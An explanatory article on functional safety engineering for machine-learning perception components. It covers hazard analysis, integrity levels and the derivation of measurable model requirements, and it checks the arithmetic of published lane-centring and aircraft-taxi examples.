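# Safety requirements for machine-learning components in safety-critical systems: what counts as sufficient mitigation

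## Safety-critical systems and what changes when a part is learned

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, car brakes, ventilators, railway signals and reactor shutdown systems. Engineers have become very good at building some of them. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites a fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

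Many such systems now contain a machine-learning (ML) component, a part that uses one or more learned models, along with the data processing they need, to carry out its function. A learned model is a program, often a neural network, whose numerical parameters an algorithm has adjusted until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Designers use learning when they cannot write the rules down, especially in perception. For example, no one has a formula for finding a pedestrian in a camera image. However, the engineering methods behind the aviation record assume that people wrote the rules.

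### Hazard, risk and integrity level

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a car leaving its lane. If the camera software misreads a lane marking, the error becomes a hazard only if the car steers by it. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and no system is free of it. Engineers therefore call a system safe when its risk is below a tolerable level. That level depends on the use, so the same aircraft may have one tolerable risk in airline service and another in military service. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all mitigations.

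Safety standards assign each function of a system an integrity level, which sets how rigorously the function must be developed based on how bad its failure would be. In general industrial practice, the safety integrity level (SIL) runs from 1 to 4. The National Academies suggest SIL 1 for traffic lights at an intersection and SIL 4 for fly-by-wire flight controls. Carmakers use the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A up to D, with ordinary quality management below A. Aviation has five design assurance levels (DAL). According to *DO-178C Guidance*, from the tool vendor Rapita Systems, the level depends on how a software failure would affect the system as a whole.

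Each scheme belongs to a standard. IEC 61508 covers programmable safety systems in general. Its software part dates from 1998, and IEC (2010) is the second edition. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date of a third. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. DO-178C covers airborne software and comes from an older line of standards that began in 1982. All three deal mainly with things that break or were built wrongly. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, deals with harm that occurs without a malfunction, when a situation exceeds what the system can do or a user misuses it in a foreseeable way.

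### One requirement, from hazard to test

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, illustrates the conventional chain. It applies the concept phase of ISO 26262 to a generic system that steers a car to keep it in its lane. The team listed 24 functions and applied seven guidewords to each, including "more than intended" and "incorrect direction". This gave 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to a vehicle hazard. For example, one function calculates the steering torque needed to return the car to its intended path. If it calculates too much torque, the car swerves out of its lane, a hazard the study calls "excessive lateral adjustment".

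Engineers applying ISO 26262 grade that hazard by estimating how severe the injuries would be, how much time the car spends in situations where the failure would be dangerous (exposure), and how well the people involved could avert the harm (controllability). On an undivided highway at 40 to 100 km/h, a swerve can end in a head-on collision, so severity is in the top class. Exposure is also in the top class because cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in such conditions. The example assumes a car that handles all driving tasks under certain conditions and calls on the driver only when it needs to. Such a driver may not react in time, so the analysts chose the worst class for controllability. Together, these ratings give ASIL D. The grade depends partly on this estimate of human behaviour, and the same table would have given ASIL C if the analysts had judged that drivers could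 normally control the swerve.

The analysts derived a safety goal from the hazard, which was to prevent excessive lateral adjustment that takes the car out of its lane, at ASIL D. They then looked for causes. For example, the control algorithm might misjudge how far another system is already turning the car and add too much torque. This analysis led to requirements on individual parts, including two on the control module. The module must check that the calculated torque is valid and correct. If the torque exceeds a set limit, the module must also notify the driver and move to a safe state, the condition engineers specify for a system that can no longer perform its function safely. Becker and colleagues give 3 newton-metres in either direction as an example of such a limit. A manufacturer may set the limit low enough for the driver to overpower the system by hand.

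Their study covers only requirements and candidate test scenarios; the software part of ISO 26262 governs the steps that follow. For the torque limit, these would roughly be that a designer specifies a unit that compares the calculated torque with the limit, a programmer writes the comparison, and a reviewer checks the code against the design and the design against the requirement. A tester then feeds in torques below, at and above the limit, and measures structural coverage, the share of the code's statements and branches that the tests have executed. A branch that no test has reached indicates either a missing test or code that doesn't correspond to any requirement.

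Engineers draw this process as a V. Requirements run down the left side in increasing detail, the code is at the bottom, and tests run up the right side, each matched to a specification on the left. When the work is complete, an assessor can trace a single line of code back to the head-on collision it helps to prevent. The developers set this out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

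### Why software safety rests on process

Nobody can predict when a particular memory chip will burn out, but engineers can measure the rate of such random hardware failures across thousands of identical chips. They can use that rate to calculate how often the system will fail, and they can fit a second chip in case the first one breaks. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for hardware faults, and Becker and colleagues adopt these in their requirements.

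Software fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or implementation, not because it wears out. Such a failure is called a systematic failure, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Running a second copy of the program does not protect against it, because the copy contains the same mistake. In *Aircraft Software Certification*, John Rushby explains that a bug always causes a failure in the circumstances that trigger it, but those circumstances arise at random, so it is reasonable to speak of the probability that a program will fail in an hour of use or on a given demand.

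That probability is hard to find. According to Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*, there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, and aviation relies instead on prescribed activities to find and remove them throughout development. The automotive industry reasons the same way. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, sum up the reasoning behind ISO 26262 as a "safety assurance principle": software that people develop with adequate rigour carries an acceptable residual risk. They count 83 software methods in the standard, from coding guidelines to integration tests, and the ASIL determines how strongly the standard recommends each one.

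An ASIL D label on a piece of code therefore records how its developers worked, not how often the code fails. The record of commercial aviation lends some support to inferring a low failure rate from the development process, but that record comes from people turning written requirements into code. The approach also does not allow developers to leave known errors in place. A hardware part can pass with a very low failure rate, but in software, as Salay and Czarnecki point out, programmers can eliminate every error on a known input, so each failed test is serious at every ASIL.

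### Where a learned part breaks the chain

The lane-centring system also has to find the lane markings, usually with a camera. Becker and colleagues derived three functional safety requirements for the lane-detection sensors. All three concern redundancy and behaviour after a fault. None specifies how accurately the sensors must detect markings when there is no fault, although the safety of a learned detector depends mostly on that accuracy.

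Salay and Czarnecki assessed whether each process requirement in the software part of ISO 26262 could apply to a learned model. One of the two obstacles they found is that nobody can write a complete specification for the tasks that engineers give to learning. An engineer can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" precisely and implement it with conventional signal processing, but cannot fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres". A figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, standing upright, is very likely a pedestrian, but that description leaves out a person in a wheelchair. It also relies on "leg" and "torso", which are no easier to define in terms of pixels than "pedestrian".

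Developers of a learned component supply examples instead, and the training data serve as a poor specification. A written requirement such as the torque limit covers every possible input, including those nobody has thought of, but a training set covers only the examples in it. The National Academies call this specification "always" incomplete, since no one can collect data for every combination of camera image and laser scan. Between the examples, safety depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two training points should produce an output between their labels. That assumption can fail badly. In one well-known demonstration, an imperceptible change to a photograph of a school bus led AlexNet, an early deep network for recognising images, to label the bus an ostrich.

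The other obstacle is that people cannot read a trained model the way they read code. In conventional software, a reviewer can point to the line that implements the torque limit. A large network contains millions or billions of numerical parameters, and no single one implements a requirement. The reviewer can still confirm that the surrounding program multiplies and adds these numbers correctly, but the behaviour that matters for safety depends on their values. A requirement can therefore be traced to the model as a whole, but not to a specific part inside it.

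Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of ISO 26262 still applies under each obstacle, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it and averaging over the four ASILs. Without a specification, but with a readable implementation, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 26 percent of the verification methods and 97 percent of the testing methods still apply. These figures are only rough estimates because they rest on Salay and Czarnecki's own judgement of which methods apply. They also treat the obstacles separately, but a deep network for perception usually presents both. In that case, at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply.

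Testing also loses one of its main checks, structural coverage. This check works for conventional code because different inputs take different paths through the code, but a neural network puts every input through the same sequence of multiplications and additions. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage. Full coverage then shows that the program contains no idle code, but not how the model will respond to a new image.

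In April 2021, SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued a "statement of concerns" about learned components in aviation. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) compares the existing standards for airborne and ground-based systems with the way developers typically build learned components, and outlines what a new standard would need. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional development assurance is not enough on its own to give adequate confidence in such components. Work on AI-specific standards followed from the statement.

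### Errors without a mistake

Even if a team collects good data, labels them carefully, trains the model properly and implements it faithfully, the model will still be wrong some of the time. In Finding 3-1 of their 2025 report, the National Academies attribute the "significant error rates" of ML components to two causes, incomplete sensing of the environment and the statistical nature of learning. A camera, for example, cannot see a child behind a parked van. Training favors whatever pattern reduces errors on the examples, which need not be the pattern the designers intended. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

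Such errors do not fit neatly into either of the conventional categories. They are systematic, because a fixed model given the same image produces the same wrong answer. Yet there may be no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining on the failed example may move errors elsewhere. Developers therefore describe a learned component by its error rate, much as they describe hardware, although its errors resemble design faults. Rushby's refinement justifies this, because inputs that arrive at random cause errors at some rate.

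The National Academies compare a 5 percent error rate on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety engineers demand of critical subsystems. They consider the 5 percent rate excellent but judge the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The two rates are not directly comparable, because the 5 percent counts wrong labels per image, while figures such as 10⁻⁹ normally count dangerous failures per hour of operation. Many wrong labels do no harm, and a camera that misses a pedestrian in one frame may detect her in the next. But whatever hid her in one frame will often hide her in the following ones too, so errors do not simply average out. Even a generous conversion between the two measures would leave a gap of several orders of magnitude.

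An error rate of this kind also holds only for a particular mix of inputs. This is why developers state an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is meant to work. An automated car's ODD might be motorways in daylight and good weather. One of Becker and colleagues' requirements is that the lane-centring system must not engage in situations it was not designed for. The ODD defines where the requirements apply for conventional software, and for a learned component it also defines the range of conditions that the training and test data have to represent.

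Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use differ from the data it was trained on. The National Academies distinguish three causes. The training data may cover part of the operational design domain poorly, as when a model trained on stop signs in clear conditions has to recognize them in harsh ones. The training data may come from a simulator whose images differ from real ones. Or the mix of cases may change, as when a hospital serving mostly veterans adopts an imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients.

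The third cause is the least obvious, because every individual case may be of a kind the model was trained on. Suppose a model errs on 1 percent of common cases and 20 percent of rare ones. If rare cases make up 1 percent of the inputs, its overall error rate is about 1.2 percent. If their share grows to a fifth, the rate rises to 4.8 percent, even though the model hasn't changed and the system may never have left its ODD.

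Models tend to be weak on rare cases because training usually minimises the average error over all examples, and an algorithm can lower that average by doing slightly better on common cases at the expense of rare ones. In road traffic, the rare cases are often the dangerous ones. In Finding 3-8, the National Academies conclude that today's ML components do not meet the standard required for safety-critical use, because the statistics behind them give rare events too little weight and offer no assurance that a model will perform equally well in every condition it meets. They propose redesigning the components to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the operating domain.

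Finding 3-8 focuses on improving the learned component itself, while Finding 3-1 implies that some errors will remain however much it improves. Both can be true, so a developer has to determine what checkable requirements the component must meet and what the rest of the system must do to keep the remaining errors from becoming hazards.

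## From a system hazard to a requirement on the model

Becker and colleagues' lane-centring analysis for NHTSA produced requirements for the redundancy of the lane sensors, but not for how accurately they must find the markings. A developer training a detector needs a figure for that accuracy, and it should be derived from the hazard of the car leaving its lane. That connection is often missing. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out that safety cases for automated driving express their requirements for the whole system, while those that researchers have proposed for learned components address only the component.

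In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025), Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York try to connect a system hazard to requirements on the model in a lane-centring system. They start from a failure rate for the car and derive numbers that a developer can measure on a test set. They call theirs the first detailed case study of its kind, although Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues had already set out to derive requirements for a pedestrian detector in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* (2020). The lane-centring study gives enough of its arithmetic for a reader to check it, and some of the steps are incorrect.

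### From the car to the lane detector

The car in the example is 1.8 metres wide and drives at a constant 31 metres per second, about 112 km/h, in a 3.7-metre-wide lane on a US highway. A camera feeds a learned lane detector, which finds the lane markings in each frame. A lane tracker uses the markings to estimate how far the car is from the centre of its lane, and a controller steers by that estimate.

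The system must keep the car's outline within the safe drivable area under all conditions in the ODD, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Shahbeigi and colleagues derive two perception requirements from this system requirement. The error in the estimated lateral position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. When the detector finds no markings, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier ones for at most 0.94 seconds.

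A car in the middle of its lane has 0.95 metres of room on each side, so an error of 0.66 metres uses about 70 percent of it. The requirements also limit how long errors can last, because one bad frame does not make a car leave its lane. A later requirement allows fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection, which matches the 0.94 seconds if the camera delivers 100 frames per second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car covers about 44 metres.

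### A template for requirements on a learned component

A conventional requirement might be that the detector shall output detected lane positions to the tracker whenever lane markings are visible. A detector that put every marking in the wrong place would meet this requirement, so Shahbeigi and colleagues use a template with eight fields. The entries shown here, for the lateral tolerance, are illustrative.

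| Field | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the ODD in which the requirement applies | Highway in sunshine |
| Condition | What must be true for the requirement to take effect | Lane markings are visible |
| Metric | A measurable quantity linked to the output | Lateral displacement error |
| Relation | How the metric must compare with the limit | Shall not exceed |
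| Acceptance criterion | The limit itself | 0.66 m |
| Input number | The number of frames over which the requirement applies | 143 consecutive frames |
| Probability of failure | How likely a violation may be | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Confidence | How firmly the requirement must hold | At least 90% |

Together, the input number and the probability of failure separate a brief error that the car can tolerate from a long one that takes it out of its lane. The confidence field is less settled and is left to later work. It is described both as the share of the time for which the condition must hold and as a measure of uncertainty about the requirement, including its failure probability. Under the first reading, a confidence of 90 percent means that the detector has to respect a bound of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ only 90 percent of the time, so the bound offers hardly any protection. Under the second, it means that developers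 must be 90 percent sure that the bound holds, so the field describes the strength of their evidence.

The York team uses this template to write four requirements on the component. One carries over the 0.66-metre tolerance for the left and right lane boundaries. Another covers false positives, where the detector reports a marking that is not there, and uses a 30-centimetre length threshold to screen out debris and fragments of worn paint. A third covers false negatives, where the detector misses a real marking. The last is the limit of 94 consecutive frames without a detection. This count includes frames with no marking to find, because the tracker has to extrapolate in those too.

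### Four numbers for the model

A developer cannot train a network directly against "no more than 143 consecutive frames". The team translates the component requirements into four that apply to the model's results on a data set:

- Accuracy, the share of all the detector's judgements that are correct, must be at least 0.889.
- Recall, the share of real markings that the detector finds, must be above 0.910.
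- Precision, the share of reported markings that are real, must be above 0.995.
- For correct detections, the mean squared error of the position must be below "0.66 m".

Each of these has a reference to the paragraph that justifies it. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) had argued in their survey of the field, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, that links between requirements need a "satisfaction argument", which explains why meeting the lower requirement is enough to meet the higher one. They found few practical methods for making these arguments for learned components. The lane-centring case is an attempt at such an argument, so the test is whether a detector that meets the four numbers would keep the car in its lane as reliably as the system requirement specifies.

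### How long errors last

The derivation uses a failure probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which Shahbeigi and colleagues describe as cumulative over 143 frames, or about 1.4 seconds at 100 frames per second. The perception budget of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ is per hour, and they show no conversion between the two. An hour contains about 2,500 non-overlapping sequences of 143 frames. If each had a failure probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the total would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 320 times the perception budget.

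The correlation between errors in neighbouring frames is a much larger source of uncertainty. Suppose first that the errors are independent. The probability of 94 misses in a row is then the per-frame probability of a miss raised to the 94th power. Even a detector that misses the markings in 79.8 percent of frames has only about a 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of missing them 94 times in a row, which is the source of the York derivation's limit of 0.798 on the proportion of frames without a detection. Correcting for the number of sequences in an hour would lower the limit only to about 0.75.

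Now suppose that errors are fully correlated, so a detector that misses one frame of a sequence misses all of them. The sequence then fails as often as a single frame does, and the per-frame miss rate must be 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. A detector that is wrong most of the time may therefore meet the same safety target, or the detector may need to be almost never wrong, depending on what we assume about the road and the camera.

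Real errors fall somewhere in between, and a simple model gives a rough idea of where. In this model, a miss follows a miss with a fixed probability, and the chance of 94 consecutive misses stays at 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average run of misses at 100 frames per second | Permitted share of missed frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 seconds | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 seconds | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
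| 0.99 | 1 second | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 | Whole sequence | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The permitted rate falls sharply once misses tend to last for a tenth of a second. At 31 metres per second, the car takes a second to pass a 31-metre stretch of worn paint, and low sun or a wet road can last much longer. Frames taken a hundredth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so for lane markings the lower rows of the table are the realistic ones.

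Shahbeigi and colleagues are aware of the problem and treat one kind of failure separately. They accept that some inputs or gaps in the data will make the detector fail every time until someone corrects the fault, and they require developers to eliminate such failures before release. If a failure found during validation is reproducible, the earlier assumptions no longer hold and the team must go back through the safety process. This rule makes sense for a stretch of road where the detector always fails. Taken literally, though, it conflicts with the accuracy requirement, because testers can reproduce every error of a fixed model, including the 11 percent that an accuracy of 0.889 allows. The rule is workable only if "failure" means an error that lasts long enough to endanger the car, and the accuracy figure does not measure how long errors last.

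### The growth model and the accuracy of 0.889

For errors that persist without being certain, the team assumes that the failure probability grows by 5 percent with each frame. With a total of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ over 143 frames, they obtain an upper bound of 0.027 on the initial failure rate, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973. They do not print the equation, but the following product gives their result:

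p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

Each factor stands for the probability that a frame fails, given that all the earlier ones have failed. Starting at 0.027, the factors pass 1 at about the 75th frame, and the last is more than 27. No probability can exceed 1, so the product is not a probability. Capping the factors at 1 raises the permitted initial rate to about 0.24, so the mistake makes the bound stricter than the growth model justifies.

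That does not make 0.027 a safe figure, because the growth model assumes very little correlation between the early misses, where correlation matters most. After a first miss, the chance of a second rises only from 2.7 to 2.8 percent. But if a shadow has hidden the marking in one frame, the chance that it still hides the marking a hundredth of a second later is far higher than 2.8 percent. The growth model multiplies together dozens of small probabilities before its failure probability reaches a realistic level, which is why the total is so low.

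Shahbeigi and colleagues set a final requirement that is looser than their own bound. An accuracy of 0.889 permits errors in 11.1 percent of cases, about four times the 2.7 percent from the growth model. They justify the difference by "architectural mitigations and offline validation results", but do not specify the mitigations or how much each contributes. A tracker that rejects implausible jumps could well make up the difference, but to rely on it, developers would need a requirement on the tracker and evidence that it still works during the long runs of errors that cause the hazard.

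The recall and precision figures have a similar weakness. The team looked for combinations of errors that keep the fraction of frames without a detection below 0.798 and the combined rate of false detections and misses below 0.027. Deriving a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995 from these limits requires a further assumption about how often markings are in view, and on a highway they nearly always are. If they appear in every frame, a recall of 0.910 allows the detector to miss them in up to 9 percent of frames, more than three times the 2.7 percent limit used to derive it.

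The position requirement limits the mean squared error to "0.66 m", but the mean squared error of distances in metres is measured in square metres. Read as 0.66 square metres, the limit would allow a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the intended tolerance of 0.66 metres. Squaring the tolerance gives a limit of about 0.44 square metres. Even that would limit only the average over a data set, which can stay low while the error exceeds 0.66 metres on every frame of one bend.

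### The same assumption in an aircraft

An example from aviation has a simpler derivation and shows the assumption more clearly. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a system that alerts pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. Aviation rules set a maximum probability for each failure according to its severity. A missing alert counts as minor because the pilots are also watching for the signs, so the limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. From this limit and an analysis of how the system can fail, Pai derives a maximum probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation that the learned component fails to confirm a sign. Engineers conventionally assign such figures only to hardware, but Pai assigns one to the learned component by the same reasoning that Rushby applies to software bugs.

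The component receives 12 images as the aircraft approaches the sign and confirms the sign if it appears in at least 6 of the model's detections. It therefore fails if the model misses the sign in 7 or more images. If the model misses each image independently with probability p, the binomial formula gives the probability of failure:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

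Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which lowers the probability of failure to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. An earlier analysis of the same system, using a different formula, gave 0.19.

Twelve images of one sign from one moving aircraft are not independent, as Pai concedes. The defence is that the formula is used to set the requirements and not to verify them, so testers must check the component on realistic, correlated sequences. This defence works for the requirement on whole taxi operations, because testers can count how many signs the component fails to confirm, but it does not work for the per-image figure. A detector might miss all 12 images of one sign in ten, perhaps because those signs are faded, and never miss any other. Its per-image miss rate would be 0.1, as required, but it would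 fail to confirm 10 percent of signs, when the target is 0.02 percent.

In the last step, the York team replaces a limit on consecutive frames with averages over individual frames, although the input-number field in its template has room for a sequence-level requirement. A model requirement closer to the hazard would limit the share of driving sequences in which the position error exceeds 0.66 metres for 143 frames. Developers could still use the per-image figure as a training goal, provided that the sequence-level requirement decides whether the component is good enough. The permitted share would be so small that showing by test that the component meets it would be far harder than measuring recall.

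### Performance and robustness

An accuracy figure means little until developers state the conditions in which the model must reach it. Engineers commonly distinguish a performance requirement, which sets how well the model must do its task, from a robustness requirement, which sets the range of conditions in which it must do so. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, treats the two separately, as does the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which a later York team takes as its starting point.

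The lane-centring study divides the operational design domain (ODD) into partial operational domains (PODs), such as highway driving in sunshine and highway driving in rain, and sets performance requirements for each. Together, the PODs must cover the whole ODD. Separate requirements are needed because an overall figure can hide poor performance in one condition. If 5 percent of the test frames show rain, a detector with a recall of 0.93 in dry weather and 0.53 in rain has an overall recall of 0.91. It could meet a requirement on overall recall but fail the same requirement applied to rain alone.

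Covering the ODD in this way takes many PODs, because conditions combine. Separate requirements for rain and for worn markings do not cover worn markings in the rain. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, count the situations for camera degradation alone. They sort its causes into five groups: manufacturing variation, ageing, usage, environment and interactions with the rest of the vehicle. Each cause has a few states. For example, a lens scratch can be absent, low or high. After removing impossible combinations, they count 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations in the five groups, and each situation yields its own requirement. That makes 252 requirements if only one group varies at a time. If all five can vary together, there are more than 80 million combinations. The researchers leave finding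 the combinations that matter most to future work.

Experts can leave out conditions that do not affect the model, but they have to know which ones those are. The lane-centring paper gives ambient temperature as an example of an attribute that may be irrelevant, while the camera paper, by an overlapping group at York, lists extreme temperature as a cause of degraded images. Both can be right, since temperature may affect the camera even if it does not affect the lane markings. A developer who considered only the road scene would leave temperature out and miss its effect on the images.

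Some of the combinations also lead to requirements that no model can meet. In the camera framework, a "high" scratch is one that impairs object detection, so no detector can be expected to perform normally with one. For such a POD, the useful requirement is that the system recognises the condition and stops relying on the camera. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe work that sets the limit by human performance instead, requiring the component to recognise an object under any change to the image that leaves a human driver able to recognise it. They also report that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of robustness, so two developers can both claim a "robust" detector and mean different things.

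When requirements apply to each condition separately, a statement about the whole ODD has to combine the results. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a safety contract for each situation, such as rain with low wind or rain with high wind. Each contract pairs beliefs about which situation the component is in with a guarantee about its safety there. The method combines these guarantees into a global one using an estimate of how common each situation is, so a change in those frequencies can break the global guarantee even if every individual contract is still sound.

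### Why the same error can be harmless or fatal

Accuracy, recall and precision count every error equally, but the harm depends on where the error occurs. Missing a pedestrian on the pavement may endanger no one, while missing one in the car's path can kill. Shahbeigi and Hawkins give the example of a speed-limit sign, which is less dangerous to miss on an empty highway than on a busy one. Severity, exposure and controllability describe a situation on the road, so engineers can assign a severity to a model error only after specifying the situation in which it occurs.

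Shahbeigi and colleagues at York illustrate this with four lane-detection errors: inventing a marking, placing it too far from the car, placing it too close, and missing it. They consider all but placing it too far away especially critical. That ranking depends on the tracker's design and the surroundings. If the tracker steers for the midpoint between the two markings, a left marking detected 1.32 metres too far out shifts the midpoint 0.66 metres to the left, and one detected 1.32 metres too close shifts it 0.66 metres to the right. Which error is worse depends on which side the oncoming traffic is on.

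Better metrics would weight errors by their consequences. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024), in *LSM*, note that researchers had begun to develop safety metrics for object detection but that lane detection still lacked adequate ones, and propose their own. The survey by Shahbeigi and Hawkins similarly concludes that neither high nor low recall translates directly into safe or unsafe operation. A developer can account for some of the context by setting stricter limits in the PODs where errors are most dangerous, for instance by requiring higher recall on bends next to a barrier than on a straight road with a wide shoulder. The York study recommends weighting errors by hazard, but its four model requirements do not yet do so.

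Context also determines whether a component receives a safety requirement at all. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) examines a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on roads that a learned perception component has judged suitable. If the component wrongly approves a road, the driver may let go when the car still needs steering. The team, from the chipmaker Qualcomm, first applied the hazard analysis of ISO 26262. Because the driver remains responsible for the car, the analysis assigned the safety goal only ordinary quality management, not an ASIL.

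They then assessed the same feature under ISO 21448, the standard for harm without a malfunction. They rated the possible injuries as severe but probably survivable, and the situation as normally controllable. ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the residual risk whatever the ASIL. For their example, Abbaspour and colleagues assumed that this risk was too high and added a requirement to confirm with diverse sensors that the car is within its ODD. Because they did not measure the risk, the example is little evidence of how dangerous such features are. It does show that a team can leave a hazardous component with no requirements if it derives model requirements only from ASIL-rated goals. In the ISO 26262 table, the injury and control ratings above result in no ASIL only if exposure is in one of the two lowest classes. A higher exposure class would have led to ASIL A or B.

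### When the model has no lane output

Deriving a recall requirement from a hazard in this way depends on having a detector that outputs lane markings. An end-to-end driving model instead turns camera images directly into a planned path or steering commands, and it may contain no identifiable signal for the position of the left lane marking. Without such a signal, developers cannot set a position tolerance, a recall figure or a limit on consecutive missed markings.

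The York system requirement still applies to an end-to-end model, because an observer can check whether the car stays within the safe drivable area without looking inside the model. But it now applies almost directly to the learned component. In the modular design, perception received just under half of the 10⁻⁸ failure budget and could rely on a tracker to bridge short gaps in its output. An end-to-end model does the work of perception and tracking, and often path planning too. Testing on labelled images is also no longer enough to check the requirement, because each steering command changes what the camera sees next. A small error can put the car in a position that was rare in the training data, where the model is more likely to make another error.

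Developers can add an output that draws the lane markings the model has found and measure its recall. This helps with diagnosis, but the steering need not depend on this output, so the model could draw every marking correctly and still steer across one. A requirement on the extra output would contribute to safety only if there were evidence that the steering depends on it. Limits on the steering command are easier to keep. The 3 newton-metre torque limit in Becker and colleagues' example applies no matter what calculates the torque, although a weak torque in the wrong direction can still take a car out of its lane if the driver does not react.

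Recent proposals for vehicle-level requirements were developed for modular systems, but they could also apply to end-to-end models. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) formulates safety requirements so that a simulator can check them. Its example combines a learned pedestrian detector with a conventional braking controller, but the simulator needs only the positions of the car and the pedestrian to check whether the car stopped before reaching the pedestrian. The same check would therefore work for an end-to-end model. A developer could also apply the contracts in *CUBICS* to the entire driving model as one component, with separate guarantees for rain, darkness and road works. In a modular system, the guarantees of one component become assumptions for the next. A single model has no such intermediate guarantees, so the developer has to support each contract with evidence about the car's behaviour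 in that situation. Evidence from a simulator is reliable only to the extent that the simulated camera images match real ones.

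## Requirements on the data and the training process

A requirement may specify that a detector's recall exceed 0.910, but the developer can work towards that only by choosing the examples, the labels and the training method. If the data contain no pedestrians at night, the model will probably detect them badly, and a test on data from the same source will not reveal the problem. Requirements on a learned component must therefore also cover its data.

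Aviation Today (2021) quotes a European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) paper that proposed shifting assurance towards the correctness, completeness and representativeness of the data. The paper identified the main challenge as generalisation, meaning adequate performance on data the model has not seen. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still holds that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

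### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring learned components, divides the work into six stages, each of which contributes part of the component's safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out the journal version of the method and applies it to a stop-sign detector for an automated car.

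| Stage | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements on the component |
| 2. Requirements | Safety requirements on the component; system and environment descriptions | Performance and robustness requirements on the model, with validation results |
| 3. Data management | Model requirements | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; a log of how the team made them; validation results |
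| 4. Learning | Model requirements; development and internal test data | A trained model; a development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and the verification data | Verification results and a log |
| 6. Deployment | The model; system and environment descriptions; the hardware specification | A log of deployment assumptions; a hardware validation report; integration test results |

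In the example, scoping produces a requirement to detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95 percent of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. False detections must stay below 1 percent per frame, and the reported position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one. Stage 2 replaces all three requirements with a minimum mean average precision of 0.90, which the model must reach across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obscuration and damage to the sign. Mean average precision combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are correct and how closely its bounding boxes fit the signs.

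A combined score of 0.90 does not guarantee 95 percent detection, so the team has to justify using the score in place of the detection requirement. For the position limit, Paterson and colleagues propose to show that any box the score counts as an error for fitting badly also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. They need to show the reverse, that every box breaking the limit counts as an error in the score. Otherwise a model could pass while putting signs in the wrong place.

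In stage 4, the team trains many candidate models and chooses the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. The team records each choice and its reason in the development log. For example, it records when it stopped training to avoid overfitting, where a model fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones. The National Academies add that developers can give errors in dangerous scenarios more weight during training.

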